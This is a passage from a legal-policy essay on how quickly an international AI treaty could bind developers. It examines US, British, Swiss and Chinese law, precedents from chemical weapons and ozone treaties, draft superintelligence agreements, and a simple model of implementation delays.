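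BIS could in principle make testing a condition for exporting an AI model, but it currently has no export control specific to models that could carry this condition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that extended export controls to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights. Even if BIS restored that category, a developer that kept its weights in the United States and sold access over the internet might not need a licence.

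President Biden came closer to the invented testing clause in October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. The order did not require them to run any particular test, because the power he used covered only information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

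### Emergency powers after Learning Resources

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president broader powers during an emergency declared over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

In 2025 President Trump relied on this act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Several small businesses and twelve states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so explicitly and usually caps the rate or duration. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation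 by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant.

The clearest consequence for an AI treaty is that a US president could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to collect a charge on imported AI chips, even if governments had agreed to pay for international inspectors that way. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports.

The ruling gives less guidance on orders that raise no money. The Court described IEEPA as a tool for sanctioning foreign actors and controlling domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce, and it declined to define the full scope of the power over imports. A president could probably still forbid American cloud companies to serve a particular foreign developer. Ordering an American developer to test a model intended for American customers would be much harder to justify, because both the threat and the dealings would be mainly domestic.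 Government lawyers might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but that argument would require a very broad reading of the act.

It is hard to predict how the justices would vote on such an order. Only Roberts and two others relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before finding that Congress has delegated a highly consequential power. Three more justices thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

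IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's outputs, or even its weights, fall within the exception.

### Executive agreements

An executive agreement doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that held up the chemical weapons treaty for years. How much it can affect companies depends mainly on what Congress has done.

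Congress can approve and implement an agreement in a single statute after the president has signed it. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed a trade agreement in November 2018, Congress passed such a statute in January 2020, and the agreement entered into force that July. Congress could do the same for an AI agreement with a simple majority in each house. This would combine the two steps, but Congress would still have to pass a statute.

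Congress can also authorise agreements in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the government make agreements that allow American technology companies to give data directly to foreign police. The United States and Britain signed one in October 2019, and it took effect three years later. The agreement removed an American legal barrier to sharing data, but the orders that companies have to obey come from British law.

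The president may join a treaty without action by Congress if existing statutes cover its requirements. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on mercury in October 2013, and the United States joined within a month because officials considered existing law sufficient. This is the quickest route, but it gives companies no duties beyond those the existing statutes support.

Presidents have also made agreements on their own authority that changed companies' legal rights. To free the American hostages in Tehran in 1981, the United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The engineering company Dames & Moore, which was suing an Iranian agency for about $3.4 million, challenged the arrangement. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because IEEPA authorised some of the measures and Congress had long accepted such settlements.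 In *Learning Resources*, Roberts described that decision as "exceedingly narrow". In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), agreements with European governments on Holocaust-era claims displaced a California law that required insurers to disclose old policies.

Neither case supports a duty to test AI models. Dames & Moore lost a way of pursuing its claim, and the insurers were relieved of a burden. Under *Medellín*, a president also needs authority beyond an international promise itself to turn that promise into domestic law. If a president agreed with China that both countries' leading developers would run certain tests, American agencies could follow the agreement in their own work and might require the tests in government contracts, but a developer that did no business with the government could decline to run them.

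### Statutes that absorb later changes

If every technical change to an AI treaty needed a new ratification, companies could face outdated limits for years. Shipping treaties avoid this delay through "tacit acceptance". Under the main convention on pollution from ships, a change to a technical annex takes effect on a set date unless objections come from a third of the member states or from states with half the world's merchant tonnage. Under this procedure, governments banned most ships in October 2018 from carrying high-sulphur fuel for their own use, and the ban entered into force about sixteen months later, on 1 March 2020.

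Such a change has to become part of national law before it binds shipowners. The American statute on pollution from ships defines the convention to include amendments that have entered into force for the United States, and it makes violating the convention unlawful. British law lets ministers write shipping regulations that refer to the latest version of a treaty. A shipowner's duties can then change without a new statute or regulation.

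The Clean Air Act works similarly for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The act defines the protocol to include "adjustments", which the protocol's members can adopt without a new ratification, and amendments that have entered into force. It does not mention the less formal "decisions" that members also take.

#### NRDC v. EPA

The D.C. Circuit considered the status of these decisions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the protocol's members adjusted it to require developed countries to stop making and using the gas by 2005, except for uses the members agreed were "critical". Congress then told the EPA to phase out the gas on the protocol's schedule.

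The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. After a deadlock, the members allowed 8,942 tonnes in March 2004, of which companies could newly produce or import up to 7,659. Under conditions in the members' decisions, each country was also supposed to take account of existing stocks and minimise its use as far as technically and economically feasible.

The EPA allowed the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the agency had not subtracted available stocks from new production and had let non-critical users draw on them. The stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption. NRDC's expert expected the rule to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

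NRDC argued that the EPA had to follow the decisions because the Clean Air Act required it to act consistently with the protocol. Judge Raymond Randolph rejected this, writing that if the decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid that constitutional problem, the court read the protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment".

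Randolph compared the case to a treaty that commits its members to saving fuel but does not specify how. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed. A later agreement might help a court interpret an ambiguous term, but the protocol contained no conditions on critical uses to interpret. The decisions therefore filled gaps, and NRDC could not enforce them. The judges added that presidents may still, within existing statutes and treaties, make agreements that limit the executive's own conduct.

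Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result on narrower grounds, namely that the protocol was silent about domestic courts and the decisions did not interpret any ambiguous term. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006) drew attention to the constitutional passage, while Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. A decision can bind a state internationally even if its courts will not apply it, so the court may have gone further than it needed to.

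#### What this means for limits on AI

Suppose an AI treaty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a committee of its members later lowers the limit to 10²⁴. If the committee does this by an ordinary decision, an American developer whose model falls between the two limits could probably ignore the change, because under *NRDC* no one could enforce it in court.

A change to the limit would have a better chance in court if the treaty put the limit in an annex with a formal amendment procedure and the implementing statute covered later amendments. The D.C. Circuit mentioned the Clean Air Act's similar wording on adjustments without criticising it. But the court did not have to decide whether an adjustment binds companies automatically, and a developer could raise the same objection about delegating power to an international body.

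The safest design is for an American agency to review each change and adopt it by rule. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company's financial projections because the agency kept the final say. An agency that reviewed an international committee's work would have a similar defence. Rulemaking would add some months to each update, but far fewer than a new statute would.

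Congress can also limit automatic updating. It tied the phase-out of methyl bromide to the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so a stricter schedule adopted later would not have bound American producers automatically.

The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a treaty. It does this through a delegated act, a quick procedure in which the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. If the EU joined a treaty with a lower threshold, the Commission could use this procedure to adopt that threshold without a new EU law.

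### Provisional application

Governments can agree to apply a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), from the United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, explains that provisional application normally creates a binding obligation. As with a treaty in force, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking that obligation. However, governments can agree at the start to apply a treaty only as far as their national laws allow.

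Britain and the EU applied their trade agreement provisionally from 1 January 2021, two days after signing it, until it entered into force that May. Britain still needed a statute to implement the agreement, and Parliament passed it in a single day. Parliament faced a fixed deadline because the earlier arrangements ended at midnight on 31 December. An AI treaty would have no such deadline unless governments set one.

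The Council of Europe's AI convention has no clause on provisional application, but its signatories could agree separately to apply it provisionally. Council of Europe members did this in 2009 for parts of a protocol on the European Court of Human Rights. In 2013, Syria declared on its own that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. The convention did not provide for this, but no member objected. The International Law Commission considers such declarations exceptional and thinks the other states should accept them expressly.

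If all the signatories applied the AI convention provisionally, governments would owe each other the appropriate measures sooner, but their developers' duties would not change. A company in a monist state could become bound earlier if a clause was directly applicable and the constitution gave provisionally applied treaties domestic force, but the convention contains few directly applicable clauses.

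### Security Council resolutions

The United Nations Security Council can bind all UN members at once, without signatures or ratifications. In April 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. This avoided the years of waiting for a treaty to enter into force, but states still had to adopt the necessary laws "in accordance with their national procedures".

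Some countries took years to pass those statutes. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act, which controls exports of sensitive goods, in 2010, six years after the resolution. In July 2025 the government used the act for a different purpose, to require permits for exporting American AI chips, so companies acquired a new duty without a new statute.

Some countries have standing laws that let the government carry out the UN Security Council's decisions. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers do so by order, but courts check that an order stays within the act. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down an order that froze the assets of people whom ministers reasonably suspected of terrorism, because it went further than the Council had required. Within weeks, Parliament passed a temporary statute to keep the assets frozen.

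A resolution has even less force in the United States if Congress disagrees with it. The Council had banned imports from Rhodesia, then under white minority rule, but Congress passed a law in 1971 that let companies import Rhodesian chrome. A federal appeals court held in 1972 that Congress was entitled to do this. Judge Edwards quoted that decision in *NRDC*.

A resolution on AI would also need at least nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Resolution 1540 aimed to keep weapons away from terrorists, which all five governments wanted. A testing resolution would restrict their own developers, so a veto would be much more likely.

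### Pledges that companies sign

Companies can also accept commitments without waiting for any government. On 9 November 2026 several heads of government and technology companies signed the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The counts may date from different times, since Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration remained open to new signatories.

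The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out that early stage.

The promise on testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text leaves that judgment largely to them. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which adds nothing in a country without such standards. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised it as toothless. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc.

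A public promise can still have some legal effect, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that announced a shutdown mechanism it did not have might face a similar case. The vaguer promise on evaluation would be much harder to enforce. A company can also avoid future liability by openly withdrawing a promise.

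Pledges may matter more as drafts for later statutes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The promise became a legal duty in under twenty months without a treaty, although only California had imposed it.

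### The democratic objection

Critics object that these shortcuts let officials impose duties that elected legislatures have not debated. The November chip rule is an example. BIS (2026) said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and affected companies had three days from its filing to its effective date. Rules made this way can also disappear quickly, as the control on model weights did after a change of president. The International Law Commission warns that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures".

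Defenders of delegation reply that the legislature already consented when it passed the export control statute, which it can still narrow or repeal, and that it cannot realistically vote on every chip threshold. Delay can also keep a democratic decision from taking effect, as it did for more than two years after the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention.

This reply is convincing where legislators keep a practical way to object, as the European Parliament does with changes to the AI Act's threshold. It is weaker for American emergency powers. Since 1983, Congress has been able to cancel a president's action only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so it may need two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency. Roberts made this point in *Learning Resources* when he explained why courts should not lightly find vast powers in an emergency statute.

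A legislature could meet much of the objection by delegating narrowly and in advance. For example, it could authorise an agency to require tests of models above a certain size, while keeping the right to reject each rule and letting the power expire after five years unless members vote to renew it. Ministers could then carry out a treaty's testing clause soon after signing the treaty, within limits that elected members had already debated.

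## How soon an AI treaty could bind developers

No government has yet signed a treaty that caps the training of the most advanced AI models, so nobody can measure how long such a treaty would take to become national law. But researchers have published drafts and proposals, and some of the wording is specific enough to test against the rules of particular countries.

### What the proposals leave to national law

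Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a full agreement of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Under Article IV, each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

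Almost every duty in the draft falls on "each Party". Article IX requires each party to create or empower an agency that can penalise banned research, and to pass or amend statutes where necessary for those penalties. Scher and colleagues cite the American chemical weapons act of 1998 as a precedent for regulating private industry. The precedent is awkward because Congress passed the act eighteen months after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

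Article V of the draft gives each party 120 days from entry into force to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. The United States needed 975 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force to put its industry rules into effect. A country that waited for the AI agreement to take effect before legislating would very probably be in breach by day 121. Even with a law in place, the deadline looks optimistic, because a table in the draft's appendix schedules registration of the smallest covered clusters for the second year.

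The fifteen articles include no rules on signature, ratification or entry into force. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such rules enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound by it, so one slow legislature could delay the treaty for every state. Negotiators would surely add a rule, which could also solve the 120-day problem by letting a state ratify only once its implementing law is ready.

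In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty. Companies could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits, and AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would judge the risk. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused and would bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. The proposal leaves open how a state would stop a company that refused. Few institutes could stop one today. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings.

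In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a cap on training compute that lasts five years, with a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw on four months' notice. If the five years ran from entry into force and a country took 32 months to issue its rules, as the United States did with chemical weapons, its developers would have enforceable duties for only the last 28 months of the term.

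On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most prominent call for a global agreement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that, at the close of a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable.

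Guterres may not get an AI treaty, and it is not clear that he is asking for one. In his Security Council speech he called for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, but for AI in general he spoke of a framework, which governments could also adopt as a political declaration. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so someone else will have to press for it. If governments choose a framework convention, the details would typically come in later protocols, each with its own ratifications. This need not add a long delay. For example, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after the framework convention on the ozone layer.

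Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even without a new treaty. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave danger does not excuse inaction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. If that duty exists, a court might order a government to act, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in *Urgenda* (2019) when it relied on human rights to order deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. But that order bound the Dutch state and let it choose how to comply. Under a similar order on AI, developers would not be bound until the state passed a statute.

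### "Prohibits and prevents" in four countries

The central ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues is Article I, under which each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Suppose Britain, the United States, Switzerland and China have all ratified, the agreement is in force, and none of them has passed an implementing law. A developer in each country starts a training run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in Article IV, and its government asks a court to stop the run.

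Parliament has not incorporated the agreement, so the British court could not apply it as law and would not need to study its wording. The run would therefore continue.

An American judge would have to interpret the text. The government's best argument is probably that "prohibits" is in the present tense, which might mean that the ban is already complete. Chief Justice Marshall similarly held in *Percheman* that a treaty had itself confirmed Spanish land grants, without an act of Congress. But the subject of "prohibits" is "Each Party", and Article IX calls for parties to pass statutes for the penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its members to prohibit conduct by people and companies, and Chief Justice Roberts treated that convention as non-self-executing in *Bond*.

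Another obstacle is Article II's definition of superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No judge could say whether a model that does not exist yet will meet that description. The draft partly solves this by presuming that any unauthorised training above the Article IV limits aims at superintelligence, so in practice most cases would depend on whether the training exceeded 10²⁴. But Article IV is again a promise by each party "to not permit" such runs, so the American developer would almost certainly win.

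In Switzerland, Article I would be valid law from the day the agreement entered into force, but it would fail the Federal Supreme Court's test for direct application because it concerns what the state must do and gives a court no rule to apply to a particular company. A ban on training is also important enough to need a federal statute under Article 164 of the constitution. The government has one quick option, a temporary ordinance, which the constitution allows against a grave and imminent threat to security or public order. It relied partly on that power to rescue Credit Suisse over a few days in March 2023. Whether a training run qualifies as such a threat would depend on how imminent the danger looked.

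China's Foreign Relations Law would oblige the state to carry out the agreement, but the Cyberspace Administration could not fine a developer under Article I alone. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation on applying treaties would not change this, because it covers only civil and commercial disputes with a foreign element. Chinese regulators can, however, write binding rules without a new statute. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version was in force by 15 August, about four months later. Such a rule could authorize modest fines.

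### The same ban, addressed to developers

Negotiators could instead put the duty directly on companies:

> No person shall conduct a training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations.

This version is precise, and the draft already defines how to count the operations. It changes the result in some countries more than others.

| Country | "Each Party prohibits and prevents" | "No person shall conduct" |
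|---|---|---|
| Britain | No effect without an act | No effect without an act |
| United States | Almost certainly needs Congress | A court might order the run to stop; fines, prison and inspections need Congress |
| Switzerland | Valid law, but no duty on the developer | The duty probably applies directly; criminal penalties need a statute |
| China | No basis for a fine | No basis for a fine; possible use in some civil disputes |

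The change is largest in the United States. The clause uses "shall", leaves no policy choice to a judge and requires no further step, so it has a fair chance of being self-executing if the Senate says nothing to the contrary. The federal government might then ask for an injunction without waiting for Congress. In *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let it sue to limit how much water Chicago took from Lake Michigan, although no statute authorised the suit. One of the grounds was the country's treaty obligations to its neighbour. A developer could argue that its own case is different, because the 1925 case involved a public body and a federal power over navigable waters.

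The Senate could remove this possibility by declaring the treaty non-self-executing, as it has done with human rights treaties.

In Switzerland, the new wording would probably satisfy all three of the court's criteria. The government could then issue an ordinance on details such as how to report the size of a training run. In Britain, Parliament would still have to pass an act, but the wording would make that easier. The act could attach the clause as a schedule and give it the force of law, much as Parliament did for airline liability in 1961, but it would also have to provide for penalties and a regulator.

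Direct wording also creates a problem that the original wording avoids, because the threshold can change. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs approval from an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. If the clause banned runs above "the threshold in force", an American judge would face the question raised in *NRDC v. EPA* of whether an international body can change a private company's legal duties. A fixed number would avoid that objection but would soon be out of date.

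Article X of the draft might work as written, without a statute. It makes contract terms that limit protected reports of violations "void and unenforceable". If a developer sued a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, an American or Swiss judge could apply the article simply by refusing to enforce the agreement, though a British judge would still need an act of Parliament. The article requires no agency, budget or penalty, and it resembles the rules on arbitration and airline liability that courts already take from treaties. Protected reports could expose hidden training runs well before any inspector arrived.

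### A model of the delay

The wait between signature and a company's first enforceable duty has four parts:

- *R*, the time from signature to ratification
- *E*, the time from ratification to entry into force
- *S*, the time the legislature needs to pass a statute
- *G*, the time the government needs to write regulations and put them into effect

If each step starts only when the previous one ends, the delay is *R + E + S + G*. If the legislature starts work on the day of signature, and its law takes effect when the treaty does, the delay is the longer of *R + E* and *S + G*.

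The American history of the Chemical Weapons Convention closely fits the first case. Ratification and entry into force took 52 months, the statute another 18 and the industry rules another 14, or 84 months in all. If Congress and the Commerce Department had done their work at the same speed alongside ratification, they would have finished in 32 months, and American chemical firms would have had their duties when the treaty entered into force, after 52 months.

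A faster timeline has to combine steps from several treaties. Britain took 14 months from signing the OECD bribery convention to its entry into force. Congress took 18 months to pass the chemical weapons statute, and the first limits on companies under the HFC statute came 12 months after it was enacted. These steps would take 44 months in sequence, or 30 if the first two began together.

To turn these figures into dates, suppose governments met Guterres's deadline and signed a treaty in November 2027:

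| Source of the figures | Steps in sequence | Steps side by side |
|---|---|---|
| United States, chemical weapons | 84 months: November 2034 | 52 months: March 2032 |
| Quick steps from three treaties | 44 months: July 2031 | 30 months: May 2030 |

These dates illustrate what would happen if an AI treaty moved at the speed of particular past treaties, but nobody knows whether it would. The second row describes a hypothetical country.

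The model still shows which step to speed up. In the side-by-side version of the chemical weapons case, passing the statute faster would have saved no time, because ratification took longer. In the quick example, ratifying a year earlier would not help companies' neighbours, customers or competitors, because the regulations would not be ready.

The model leaves out one thing that can shorten the wait and one that can lengthen it. A legislature can let its law take effect before the treaty does, as Congress did with HFCs, and then only *S + G* counts. If a regulator already has the power it needs, *S* drops out too, and the November 2026 chip rule shows that *G* can be as short as three days. Negotiation comes before signature and can take longer than everything else. By Scher and colleagues' account, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing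 the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, and it entered into force only in 1994.

### Setting the delay beside AI progress

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated how quickly they are improving. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

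A 30-month delay contains a little over eight such doublings. If the trend held, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to roughly 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Over 84 months, it would double about 23 times and reach about 140,000 working years.

The second figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to read either as a forecast. A trend measured over a short period may slow down or speed up, and nobody has tasks of that length to test. METR's tasks also largely involve software, so a doubling of the horizon does not mean that a model is twice as dangerous or useful. The delays come from treaties about chemicals, gases and bribes, so they may not hold for AI. A treaty that really capped training would also change the trend, perhaps even beforehand if companies expected it to come into force.

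A treaty's numerical limits can become outdated before they bind anyone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after 30 months a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty was signed. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. After seven years, the same cap would be more than 2,000 times looser. Scher and colleagues' draft tries to slow this by restricting research into better training methods, but that restriction would need national laws too.

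### The states that matter most

An AI treaty could achieve much with far fewer members than the 193 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Finke puts China's models about seven months behind those of the United States. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If Congress passed its statute two years before China issued its rules, or the other way round, developers in the country that acted later could overtake their rivals in the meantime.

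AI chips depend on companies in a few more countries. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use, and two of the main makers are in South Korea. China is building its own supply chain, so control over these firms will probably matter less with time.

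The Netherlands could act quickly on this part of a treaty. Its government published a licensing rule for exports of advanced chipmaking machines on 30 June 2023 and put it into effect on 1 September. Taiwan might not be able to join a treaty, because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty. Whether or not Taiwan joins, TSMC's duties would come from Taiwanese law.

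Countries without developers or chip factories matter mainly because developers could move there. Finke reports that a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months, much less than any of the delays in the model. Export controls on chips could prevent such moves while other legislatures pass their own laws, as long as the few countries that supply the chips apply the controls.

Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants a globally inclusive framework. Such a framework could still take effect quickly if the treaty enters into force once a handful of named states have ratified it. If it required, say, sixty ratifications, developers' duties would depend on parliaments in countries that have no AI developers to regulate.

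### What existing AI laws could carry

Some governments already have some of the powers they would need to carry out a treaty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also run its own evaluations and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A treaty on testing could therefore take effect in the EU largely through existing powers. A cap on training would need more than these powers, because the act regulates models that companies put on the market and would be hard to use against one that a developer trained in Europe and kept for research.

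South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the government. A presidential decree sets the size threshold, now 10²⁶ operations, so the government could lower it to match a treaty without asking the National Assembly. But the act caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, which would hardly deter a company that spends billions on training.

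In the United States, California's law on frontier models also starts at 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York passed a similar law in December 2025. These laws could implement a treaty's reporting rules for companies that do business in those states. But California's threshold is in the statute, so the state legislature would have to amend it if a treaty set a different one. If the federal government relied on state laws to meet its treaty obligations, states could still repeal them, and it cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme.

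None of these laws bans training above a given size. Their thresholds are 10 to 100 times higher than the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than the draft's monitoring threshold. A treaty built on audits and reports, like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, would fit existing law much better than a cap would.

Elsewhere, governments have mostly written guidance. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. They argue that countries can fill such gaps now, before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit. In the model, that would mean starting *S* before signature, which is probably the easiest way to shorten the delay. But a parliament that guesses the treaty's terms wrongly will have to amend its law.

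### Whether law or politics is the bottleneck

The treaty histories are strong evidence that an AI treaty would be delayed while countries wrote it into national law. The United States and Britain ratified treaties long before they had workable rules for companies, and dozens of governments still lack complete chemical weapons laws. If so, a treaty signed in 2027 would change little for developers until the 2030s, and anyone who wants developers bound sooner would have reason to work on statutes now.

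Others think the difficulty lies almost entirely in reaching agreement. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers consider treaties infeasible in the short to medium term, because of geopolitical and economic competition and because treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British research institute Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

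In September 2026, President Trump brought together a group of technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press on. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had warned that month that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

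There is also good evidence that legislatures can act quickly on a treaty when politicians want them to. Parliament passed the statute for Britain's trade agreement with the EU in a day. Congress regulated HFCs before the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment, because industry and both parties wanted the same timetable.

The two views are closer than they look, because much of the legal delay in these histories was political. Congress took 18 months to pass the chemical weapons statute, a period that included a presidential veto over sanctions on Iranian missile suppliers. The Constitution gave a second group of politicians the chance to delay the statute, but did not require them to take so long. "Political agreement" can therefore mean an agreement between governments or a majority in each legislature, and the first does not guarantee the second. For example, two American presidents wanted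 to comply with the *Avena* judgment but could not get Congress to pass a statute.

For a treaty on frontier AI, politics is clearly the larger obstacle today, since governments have not begun to negotiate one. After signature, how much politics delayed the treaty would depend on why governments had signed it. If a serious accident had frightened the public in the United States and China, legislatures would probably act in weeks, much faster than the 84-month case suggests. If two leaders had struck a bargain that their own parties disliked, the process might take longer than 84 months.

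Even strong political will would not remove *G*. A frightened parliament can ban large training runs quickly, but a regulator still has to hire people who understand the technology and find out who owns the chips. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it will take another two to five years to develop hardware that monitors chips remotely and is secure enough to resist a determined state. Until then, companies would have to let inspectors into their data centres to monitor the chips on site.
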